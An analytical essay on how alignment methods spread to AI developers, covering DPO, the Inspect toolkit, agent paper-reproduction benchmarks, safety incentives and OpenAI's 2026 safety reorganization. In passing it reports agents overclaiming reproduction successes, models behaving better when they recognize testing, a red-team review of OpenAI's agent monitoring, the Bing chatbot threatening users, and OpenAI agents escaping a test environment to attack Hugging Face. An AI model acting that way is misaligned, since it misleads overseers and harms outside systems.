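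DPO spread quickly. By March 2024, ten months after the paper appeared, Huang and colleagues named three models that developers had trained with it: Zephyr from Hugging Face, Tulu from the Allen Institute for AI, and Mixtral from Mistral. The DPO paper lists all six of its authors at Stanford University, one of them also at the research institute CZ Biohub, and there is no sign that any of the three developers had hired one of them. This is good evidence that a training method can reach developers without their hiring any of its authors. It doesn't rule out help by email, and it is weaker evidence about the largest developers, which publish less about how they train their models.

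Some users may not have needed the paper either, because a popular software library, TRL, included the method. DPO's readers had also spent years on the older method and already had starting models, public collections of human comparisons and a good idea of what success looked like. The equation gave them the part that was new. A developer without those other resources and that experience would have found the paper much less useful.

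DPO is easy to copy, but it isn't equivalent to what it replaced. When Huang and colleagues trained both kinds of model on the same comparisons, the rewards implied by DPO predicted people's choices less accurately than a separate reward model did, at all three model sizes they tried. A developer that adopted DPO because it was simple could have lost some accuracy without noticing.

In these forms, both methods are now mainly of historical interest. Reinforcement learning is still central in 2026. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. But such runs can reward things other than human preferences, such as code that passes its tests, and developers disclose too little about their newest models for outsiders to tell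 how much either method still contributes.

### Software between the paper and the person

Released code can include details that the authors never thought to mention, because a program won't run unless somebody has specified them. An example from safety testing is Inspect, free software for testing AI models that the UK government's AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, released in May 2024. According to its documentation, a user can install Inspect with one command and run the same test on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google by changing the model's name.

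The best-documented users of Inspect are organizations that test other companies' models. The AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* reports that Apollo Research tried Inspect for three months and then abandoned its own testing software. Apollo said Inspect had features that would have taken it months to build. A METR staff member quoted by the institute says METR has built its testing platform on Inspect. Other governments' institutions use it too. This fits the original plan, since the UK government's *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* presented Inspect as a building block for safety institutes, research organizations and universities.

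The institute doesn't name any AI developer among the users. The documentation's examples show that anyone can test the big developers' models with Inspect, not that the developers use it themselves. There is limited first-hand evidence for OpenAI. Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), most of them at OpenAI, report in *PaperBench* that they based their AI agent on one supplied with Inspect but ran it with another program, nanoeval. So OpenAI researchers have reused part of Inspect in published work, but this doesn't show that the company uses it to check models before release.

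Software alone is also not enough for serious testing, which needs a safe place to run untrusted code, a way to track and pay for calls to models, and a lot of computing power. The institute says that much of this work is invisible and rarely documented, and that every team builds it from scratch. It has since published a guide to how its own staff do it, which codifies knowledge that was mostly unwritten. A user still has to decide which behaviors are worth testing and whether to believe the results.

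### Can AI agents do the rebuilding?

If an AI agent can rebuild a method from its paper, a developer may not need the authors or even an experienced engineer. PaperBench tests this with 20 machine learning papers from a leading 2024 conference, one of which studies how DPO makes a model less toxic. Agents must write their own code without looking at the original, and a second AI model grades it against weighted requirements, which total 8,316 across all the papers.

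In April 2025 the best agent in the main test, which used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, met 21 percent of the requirements. Researchers who had or were studying for PhDs in machine learning also tried some of the papers. On three papers, the best of three human attempts scored 41.4 percent after 48 hours of work, while OpenAI's o1 model scored 26.6 percent.

An author of each paper helped write its list of requirements, and the agents and people who made these attempts received the authors' clarifications of points the paper had left unclear. The scores therefore probably overstate how much can be learned from a paper alone.

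Agents have improved much since then. *ReproAgent* (2026) reports a score of 73.7 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a version of PaperBench that grades code without running it. An early agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored 19.8. But code that looks right may still fail to reproduce the result, and Starace and colleagues found that scores on this version were only weakly related to scores on the full benchmark. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) found no newer results for the full comparison with people.

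Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, ran a stricter test on 100 papers from a 2025 conference. An agent had to reproduce one main result from each paper, using whatever the authors had released. The highest success rate was 41 percent for papers with code, data and a trained model, 27 percent when the agent had to train the model itself, and 15 percent when it also had to write the code.

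Part of this drop may come from differences between the papers, since no paper appeared in more than one group. Authors who release everything may also write clearer papers or do work that is easier to repeat. But the successful attempts also suggest that having the code helps a lot. The agent ran the authors' own program in 58 of the 73 successes, compared with 160 of the 299 classified failures. When code was missing, agents often wrote the whole method without checking any piece of it against the paper's numbers.

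Agents do much better when they only have to rerun complete code. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Code received the original code for 54 papers and got 93.4 percent of the individual results right.

The tests also revealed gaps in the papers and code. Only 20 of the 100 papers in RECLAIM gave enough information to read off how much computing the experiment needed. For seven papers, a setting in the released files differed from the one in the paper. The files may be the better guide to what the authors did, but then the paper misdescribes the method. The Gradient's *Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning* argues that if nobody can repeat a result without the authors' code, the paper may have missed what made it work, which could even be a bug in the code.

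None of these figures is a good estimate of the best that AI can do at the end of 2026. Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of the cost, and the other tests used models that newer ones have since surpassed. In the summer of 2026, a large public effort let participants use coding agents to reproduce any paper from that year's International Conference on Machine Learning. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that automated judges confirmed at least one claim in 51 percent of the 2,226 papers examined, and every claim tested in 12 percent (266 papers). Teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers. Missing code and data were again an obstacle, and many teams could afford only small versions of the experiments.

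People have had more success without the authors' code when they had more time. One long effort, which Salunkhe and colleagues cite, reproduced 162 of 255 machine learning papers. This shows that many papers contain enough information for a skilled and patient reader to reproduce them. It doesn't show that people are better than today's agents, because the agents were tested on different papers and by a different standard of success.

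### What cheap reproduction leaves out

An attempt in RECLAIM cost about $12 on average, including computing, and each confirmed success cost $66. At that price, an agent can try ten values for a setting the paper omits, as long as the paper reports a result to aim for. This should shorten the codification lag for details that were simply left out of the paper. It also gives a developer something like a cheap substitute for a scientist hired to judge which papers are worth trying.

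Authors could also shorten the lag by giving an agent a draft before publishing and seeing where the agent goes wrong. This might even catch some tacit details. The laser builders who used short leads didn't know that the length mattered, but they could have learned this from a stranger's failure with a long lead.

The savings may not extend to experiments on the scale of a large developer's training, where the developer can't try ten versions of everything. Agents in RECLAIM also did worse on papers that needed more computing, and in the most demanding group they succeeded once in 48 attempts. They used only about 6 percent of their available computing time, so more time alone would not have helped.

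Making reproduction cheaper also doesn't give outsiders access to secret data. If a method depends on thousands of conversations that a company won't release, an agent can make a substitute, but if the reproduction fails, the developer has little evidence of whether the method or the substitute caused the failure.

Success is also hard to judge because agents are often wrong about their own work. In RECLAIM, agents claimed 128 successes, but the grader confirmed only 73, including some that the agents had not claimed. *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (2026) therefore requires records and separate checks, and doesn't accept an agent's final message as proof.

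For most machine learning papers, these checks can be simple, because success means matching a published number. For an alignment method, matching the number may not be enough, because a model may recognize that it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would. An agent could then reproduce the published score exactly, and the method could still fail in use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) described three ways of checking a model, each of which OpenAI says has shortcomings: fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and deliberate attempts to expose bad behavior. If a developer with full access to its models needs several imperfect checks, a paper is unlikely to tell its readers how to be sure that a method has worked.

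Reproducing a method helps a developer least with fitting it into the developer's own training. A method that works on a small public model may stop working when a later stage of training changes the same behavior. The developer's staff and agents can look for such problems because they can see the whole training process. The method's authors know what its failures look like, but they can't see that process unless the developer gives them access.

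A developer can learn from outside researchers without hiring them. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week review by employees of two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, who had deep access to OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the wider checks that followed. OpenAI was already making changes during the review, so the reviewers can't take credit for all of them.

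## Does the evidence predict that alignment methods will reach AI developers through hiring?

METR and Redwood Research staff examined OpenAI's internal systems without taking jobs there. A reader of the studies on hired inventors might still expect such cases to be exceptions, based on an argument with five premises.

1. New alignment methods have a large tacit part.
2. Tacit knowledge passes mainly through joint work.
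3. Hiring is the main form of joint work open to AI developers.
4. What a recruit knows spreads to other people at the developer.
5. A developer that has the know-how will use it.

If all five premises are true, alignment methods will reach developers mainly through hiring. But if each had an 80 percent chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all five are true would be only about one in three. The conclusion could also be true for a different reason. For example, a developer might hire a method's author because the developer shows its systems only to employees, even if nothing about the method is tacit.

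### Know-how and who carries it

Alignment methods vary a lot in how much tacit knowledge they require. DPO spread without any sign that developers had hired its authors, and much of what was missing from accounts of the older method could have been written down. The best counterargument is that developers can't use an equation to determine whether a model has really become safer, and judging that is partly tacit. So premise 1 is true of methods whose success is hard to measure, but doubtful for the rest.

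The laser builders and the Glasgow physicists support premise 2, but an Australian group replicated the sapphire result independently. AI agents have made this kind of independent replication cheap in machine learning, except in a developer's largest training runs. There, an hour with someone who has seen the method fail could save a great deal of money. Working together is probably the fastest way to pass on tacit knowledge, but it isn't the only way.

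Premise 3 has less support. Most star scientists worked with firms while keeping their university posts, and most of the laser transfers took only visits and calls. A defender of the premise can answer that AI developers are unusually secretive, so an outsider can't learn how a method fits with their training. But the METR and Redwood review shows that a developer can open its systems to people it doesn't employ. The reviewers were testing a monitoring system, though, and installing a new training method might take longer and require more trust.

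*Contributing to Technical Research in the AI Safety End Game*, an essay about alignment researcher Owain Evans's work, also counts against premise 3. It reports that the time between outside publication and use in the most advanced models was extremely short, and suggests that a developer might apply the right technique within weeks, which is hardly long enough to recruit someone. But many of the people who did the work collaborated with developers or joined them, so we can't assume that the papers alone were enough.

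Premise 4 is about half right. Singh and Agrawal found that almost half of a firm's extra use of a recruit's ideas comes from the recruit herself. They quote the economist Herbert Simon's warning against talking about organizations as if they could know things, since individuals hold the knowledge and may take it with them when they leave. A recruit may also help her colleagues use other people's work. After hiring an inventor, firms cited comparable patents by inventors they hadn't hired somewhat more often, and Singh and Agrawal tentatively suggest that the recruit made the firm better at absorbing knowledge in her field. The firm may equally have been moving into that field anyway.

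A method can reach a developer even if premise 4 is false, because the recruit can apply the method herself. Premise 4 affects whether the developer can keep using it without her.

### If the author leaves

Suppose a developer uses an alignment method in about 50 training runs or tests a year, then hires the method's author. If hiring her raises that number by 202 percent, Singh and Agrawal's estimate for patents, the developer would use the method about 150 times a year. By the study's shares, the author would account for 46 of the 100 extra uses, people who have worked with her for 22, and everyone else for 32.

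After a few years she leaves. The table shows what remains under three different assumptions.

| What happens when she leaves | Extra uses left, out of 100 | Total uses left, out of 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Only her own uses stop | 54 | 104 (69%) |
| Her past collaborators stop too | 32 | 82 (55%) |
| Colleagues take over half of her uses | 77 | 127 (85%) |

The developer keeps more than half of its total use in all three cases, but in the worst one it loses about two thirds of the extra use it gained by hiring her. Keeping her longer helps only a little. Recruits made about half of the extra use when they arrived and still made more than a third eight years later. If only her own uses stop, a developer that loses her in the first year keeps about 50 of the 100 extra uses, and one that loses her after eight years keeps fewer than 67. Singh and Agrawal's abstract for the published version of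 the study gives the overall increase as 219 percent, which would lower the starting figure, to which the 100 extra uses are added, from 50 to about 46 and change little else.

The example probably exaggerates the immediate loss. A patent citation marks a new invention, which someone has to think of, but an alignment method built into a training program runs every time the program does, even after people leave. The loss is more likely to appear later, when the developer changes its training and none of the remaining staff can tell whether the method still works.

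### Whether a developer will use what it knows

Biotechnology firms wanted star scientists' knowledge because they could sell drugs developed from it. A safety method may delay a release, make a model refuse more requests or use computing power, and the people it protects may not be customers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this a market failure. Companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are spread out, delayed or hard to trace. If someone uses an AI system to make sexual images of a woman without her consent, most of the harm falls on her rather than on the company that built the system.

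Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest evidence against premise 5 in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. Drawing on more than 100 contributors, including people at the leading developers, they conclude that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. They consider the science on child sexual abuse material and similar images fairly mature. The main obstacles are agreeing on standards, getting companies to adopt them, and making safeguards that users can't easily strip out. These are expert judgments, not a count of incidents. But if they are right, hiring another expert would have helped in such cases only if she could also change what the developer was willing to do.

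Adopting an alignment method also takes computing power. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a developer that initially devotes 50 percent of its computing power to making models more capable, 45 percent to customers and 5 percent to safety research. Any extra for safety has to come from one of the other two. These shares are assumptions, but every developer has to divide its computing power among these uses, and hiring a researcher who knows a demanding method doesn't add the computing power needed to run it.

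*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) argues that developers are more likely to adopt methods with what researchers call a low safety tax. In the paper, this means that a method is simple to add and does little to reduce a model's general abilities. The paper's own method adds artificial documents to the training data, which requires no new algorithm. Developers should also be able to use a method like this with little help from its author. Hiring may therefore matter least for the methods that developers are most willing to adopt.

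Developers who adopt only easy alignment methods may gain less protection than they expect from adding a third or fourth. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compared how different techniques could fail and tentatively concluded that easy ones tend to share the same weaknesses, while some expensive ones avoid them. One of the expensive techniques is iterated distillation and amplification, in which a person works with many copies of a trusted AI system and developers train a stronger system to imitate the whole team.

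Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, examined which safety work companies had reason to do. They sorted 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. About 39 percent were on improving human feedback and 24 percent on interpretability, the attempt to work out what happens inside a model. They found no papers on the risks from AI systems interacting with each other or on controlling a model that might be working against its developer.

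They then asked whether each kind of work would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful. Human feedback did well on usefulness because it makes chatbots much more helpful. Work to stop models from seeking power did badly because restricting models in this way could make them worse at long, complicated tasks. Interpretability might help a company satisfy regulators, but progress in it might also encourage governments to demand explanations that companies would find burdensome.

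Delaney and colleagues expected little growth in companies' incentives to work on interactions between AI systems, on systems that are safe by design, or on deliberately creating small misaligned models to study. They did not include control in this list, and by 2026 OpenAI was monitoring its own agents. That fits their reasoning, because a company whose agents can damage its own systems has a selfish reason to control them. But their data are now old and cover only published research, and a company can study a method for years without using it in a product.

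*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) gives a more precise account of why incentives may fall short. It models one AI provider that sells access to several competing companies, such as travel agencies whose chatbots sometimes give customers bad legal advice about cancellations. Safer AI saves the agencies money, so the provider can charge more for it. But the provider has to bargain over the price with each agency, so it may get only part of the benefit and spend too little on safety. In the model, a required minimum level of safety raises spending, although a very strict one could slow adoption or drive the provider out of the market.

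Tsoy assumes that more safety training never makes a model less useful, and still finds that the provider may invest too little in it. If safety training did make models less useful, the shortfall could be larger. Tsoy deliberately leaves out catastrophic risks, most of whose victims would have no contract with anyone in the market.

Developers nonetheless have good reasons to adopt some methods.

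- *Commercial*: Casper and his coauthors report that worries about reliability and security are among the main things keeping businesses from using AI agents. A method that makes agents more dependable should help a developer sell them.
- *Legal*: a developer may need a method to comply with the law or to defend itself in court. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025) proposes requiring developers to carry insurance against catastrophes, so that insurers would insist on minimum precautions.
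- *Reputational*: when Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot, it threatened some users, and the company's reputation suffered. Delaney and colleagues also expect a good safety record to attract customers and skilled staff.

These incentives favor work on harms that customers, courts or journalists notice. But *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) argues that developers may avoid researching or publicizing problems with products they already sell, because the findings could hurt sales or invite regulation.

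Developers also differ in how they respond to the same incentives. *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy* (P(doom) is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe) argues that cautious developers will adopt outside safety research more than reckless ones, because their leaders' values partly protect them from financial pressure. The paper offers no data, and it concedes that even the worst developers may adopt a little. If it is right, safety researchers who want jobs at developers will mostly join the cautious ones, where they make the least difference.

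Premise 5 is therefore true of methods that improve a product or solve a problem the developer already worries about, but often false of other methods. Hiring should matter most for methods that a developer wants but can't easily get to work, because it will copy a simple, profitable method from the paper and may ignore an unprofitable one even if it employs the author.

A recruit might also make her employer want a method by persuading her colleagues, as the lead investigators of cancer drug trials seem to have persuaded nearby doctors. This could speed up adoption, but only if the people who run training listen to her.

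### Where the safety team sits

In July 2026 OpenAI merged its safety and research organizations. Its safety teams now report to Mia Glaese, now vice president of research and safety, and its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, is leaving. Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* quotes Mark Chen, the chief research officer, saying that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and products. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put safety under a research leader.

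The merger could help a recruit get her method used. If her team sees a model only after training, it can recommend delaying the release but can't easily change how the model learned. Inside the research organization, she could add her method while colleagues are still planning the training. But an executive who is responsible for both progress and safety has to trade one against the other, and a safety team may find it harder to object to a decision its own boss made.

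There isn't enough public information to say which effect is larger. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists several other recent departures from safety and alignment work, including those of Joshua Achiam, former head of mission alignment, and Sandhini Agarwal, who led safety teams. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July, but OpenAI denies this. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI preparedness team* that nobody disputes the new arrangement, in which senior staff on existing teams are responsible for areas such as biological and cyber risk.

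A separate safety team doesn't guarantee influence either. In 2023 OpenAI promised 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years, to its work on aligning superintelligent AI. *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* cites a report in Fortune that the team doing this work never got what OpenAI had promised. A safety team's place on the organization chart may matter less than whether it has computing power and can change a training run.

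A researcher with access to OpenAI's records could check whether methods from its safety teams entered training sooner after July 2026 than before. If they did, the merger might not be the cause, because that summer OpenAI's agents also escaped a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, which gave the company another reason to adopt them faster.

### Predictions that could fail

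If the argument from know-how is largely right, we should see the following patterns.

| Prediction | Data that would test it | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Developers near the author adopt first, where "near" means they employ her or work with her | Dates of first use from technical reports and internal records, matched with job histories and joint papers | Developers with no ties to the author adopt just as early |
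| Other developers catch up once good code is available | Dates of code releases, compared with adoption of similar methods that have no public code | Adoption by developers without ties doesn't speed up after the release |
| Developers that hire no one from the field adopt slowly | Adoption dates for all developers, with separate records of hiring, consulting and joint projects | They adopt as fast as those that hire, or consulting closes the whole gap |
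| Use falls after the author leaves | Internal logs of training runs and tests before and after departures | Use continues as before, even after the developer changes its training |
| Hiring matters less for simple methods | Ratings of each method's complexity, made before looking at who adopted it | The advantage of hiring is as large for methods like DPO as for complicated ones |

Consulting needs to be recorded separately from hiring. Otherwise, a test of the third prediction would show only that contact with the author matters, not that the author has to change employer.

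If incentives drive adoption instead, methods that improve a product should spread quickly whether or not anyone changes jobs. A researcher could test this by having people rate each method's commercial value and checking whether the ratings predict adoption better than ties to the method's author do.

Choosing whom to compare would be difficult. As with patents, a developer may hire an author because it has already decided to adopt her method, so researchers would need to look for signs that it was using the method before she arrived. An author may also leave because her employer has lost interest in the method, so a departure for unrelated reasons, such as illness or a partner's move to another country, would be better evidence.

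There are also only a few large developers. Following 30 methods at eight developers would give 240 method-developer pairs, but pairs at the same developer have a lot in common, so they would be less informative than 240 independent observations. The largest developers disclose little about their training, so researchers may have to start with companies that release their models and training details. Those companies probably depend less on hiring because they already share so much code.

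### Reasons for and against joining a developer

*Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) explains in detail why Joe Carlsmith made one such move. He had spent nearly seven years at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization, much of it writing about risks from AI. He left to help Anthropic design the document that describes how its model Claude should behave. He thought his background suited the work, and that developers can do some useful things outsiders can't, such as aligning the most advanced models and sharing what they find.

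Carlsmith also wanted to see how his ideas about alignment would work in practice, and to work with the people most likely to put the best approaches into use. He expected to learn a great deal, so he joined partly to acquire know-how from the developer. Studies of learning by hiring look at knowledge moving the other way, from the recruit to the employer.

He takes two objections to such moves seriously. The first is that Anthropic already employs too many of the people who worry most about AI safety, which may encourage groupthink and leave other organizations short of talent. He calls this a real concern and accepts that he is adding to it. The second is that Anthropic may do more harm than good by intensifying the race to build powerful AI. He tentatively thinks the company does more good, but he puts the chance that this technology destroys humanity's future at 10 percent or more and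 does not exempt Anthropic.

Hiring by AI companies can greatly weaken outside research even when each move makes sense on its own. A university researcher who joins a company mostly helps her employer, when she could have published methods for every developer and might have trained students whom several developers would have hired. If the best people in a small field all leave for companies, few may remain outside to invent the next method.

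Independence from developers matters most for people who judge whether a model is safe. Delaney and colleagues point out that developers have a reason to design tests their models will pass. Paying outsiders to do it only partly solves this, because a developer may prefer to hire lenient ones. The field therefore needs some skilled evaluators whose income doesn't depend on the companies they evaluate.

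Carlsmith negotiated some protection for his independence. Anthropic has to approve what he publishes about his work there, but he can write freely about other topics, including AI, if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He also planned to keep his finances secure enough that he could afford to leave or see his Anthropic shares lose value. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of his essay asked why he would accept shares at all, since he might have to conclude that more training or a release was unsafe and would then lose money by saying so. The objection is a good one, because even if he can afford the loss, it would be easier to be honest if he held no shares.

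Not everyone can get such terms. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for very advanced AI, said he left the company in 2024 partly because of limits on what he could publish.

Finally, safety researchers can speed up AI development. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which researchers first developed as a safety technique, also made chatbots far more useful. Someone who is good at diagnosing why a model misbehaves will often be good at diagnosing why it performs badly. Carlsmith thinks some people in AI safety have worried too much about this, though he sees arguments on both sides. The worry is most serious when an employer is in a hurry and can easily redirect a recruit's safety work toward products.

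### Ways to work together without a permanent move

Researchers can give developers much of the same help without becoming permanent employees.

| Arrangement | What it can pass on | How many developers it reaches | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secondment: a researcher works at a developer for a fixed period, then returns | Know-how in both directions, including how the method fits with the developer's training | One at a time | She may be unable to use or publish what she learned |
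| Consulting | Advice on specific problems and on results to distrust | Several, unless the contract is exclusive | She may not see enough to spot a problem nobody asks about |
| Embedded auditors: outsiders who test a developer's systems from inside | Where the developer's safeguards fail | Several in turn | The developer controls their access and may prefer lenient ones |
| Shared code | Every detail the program needs to run | Everyone | It can't judge an unexpected result or persuade a reluctant developer |

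A secondment gives a method's author most of the contact of a hire without the permanent move, so it comes closest to testing whether the author needs to change employer. A few short visits were enough for the Glasgow physicists. For an alignment method, a month inside a developer followed by regular calls might work as well as a hire, but nobody seems to have compared the two.

Developers could also share methods with each other. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) argues that competition may push them to cut corners on safety, and that collaborating on safety research is one way to avoid this. Such collaboration could spread a method from one developer to the rest without anyone changing jobs. But competition also gives each developer a reason to withhold any safety method that also improves its products.

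The best choice depends on what is preventing adoption. If the method is simple, good code may be enough. If developers want a complicated method but can't get it to work, its author can help several of them through secondments or consulting. If they could use it but don't want to, a law or an insurance requirement is more likely to help than another expert. Hiring is most clearly better when the work never reaches a finished form that others can copy. Carlsmith's job is an example. As Claude becomes more capable, Anthropic will probably have to keep revising its description of how the model should behave.
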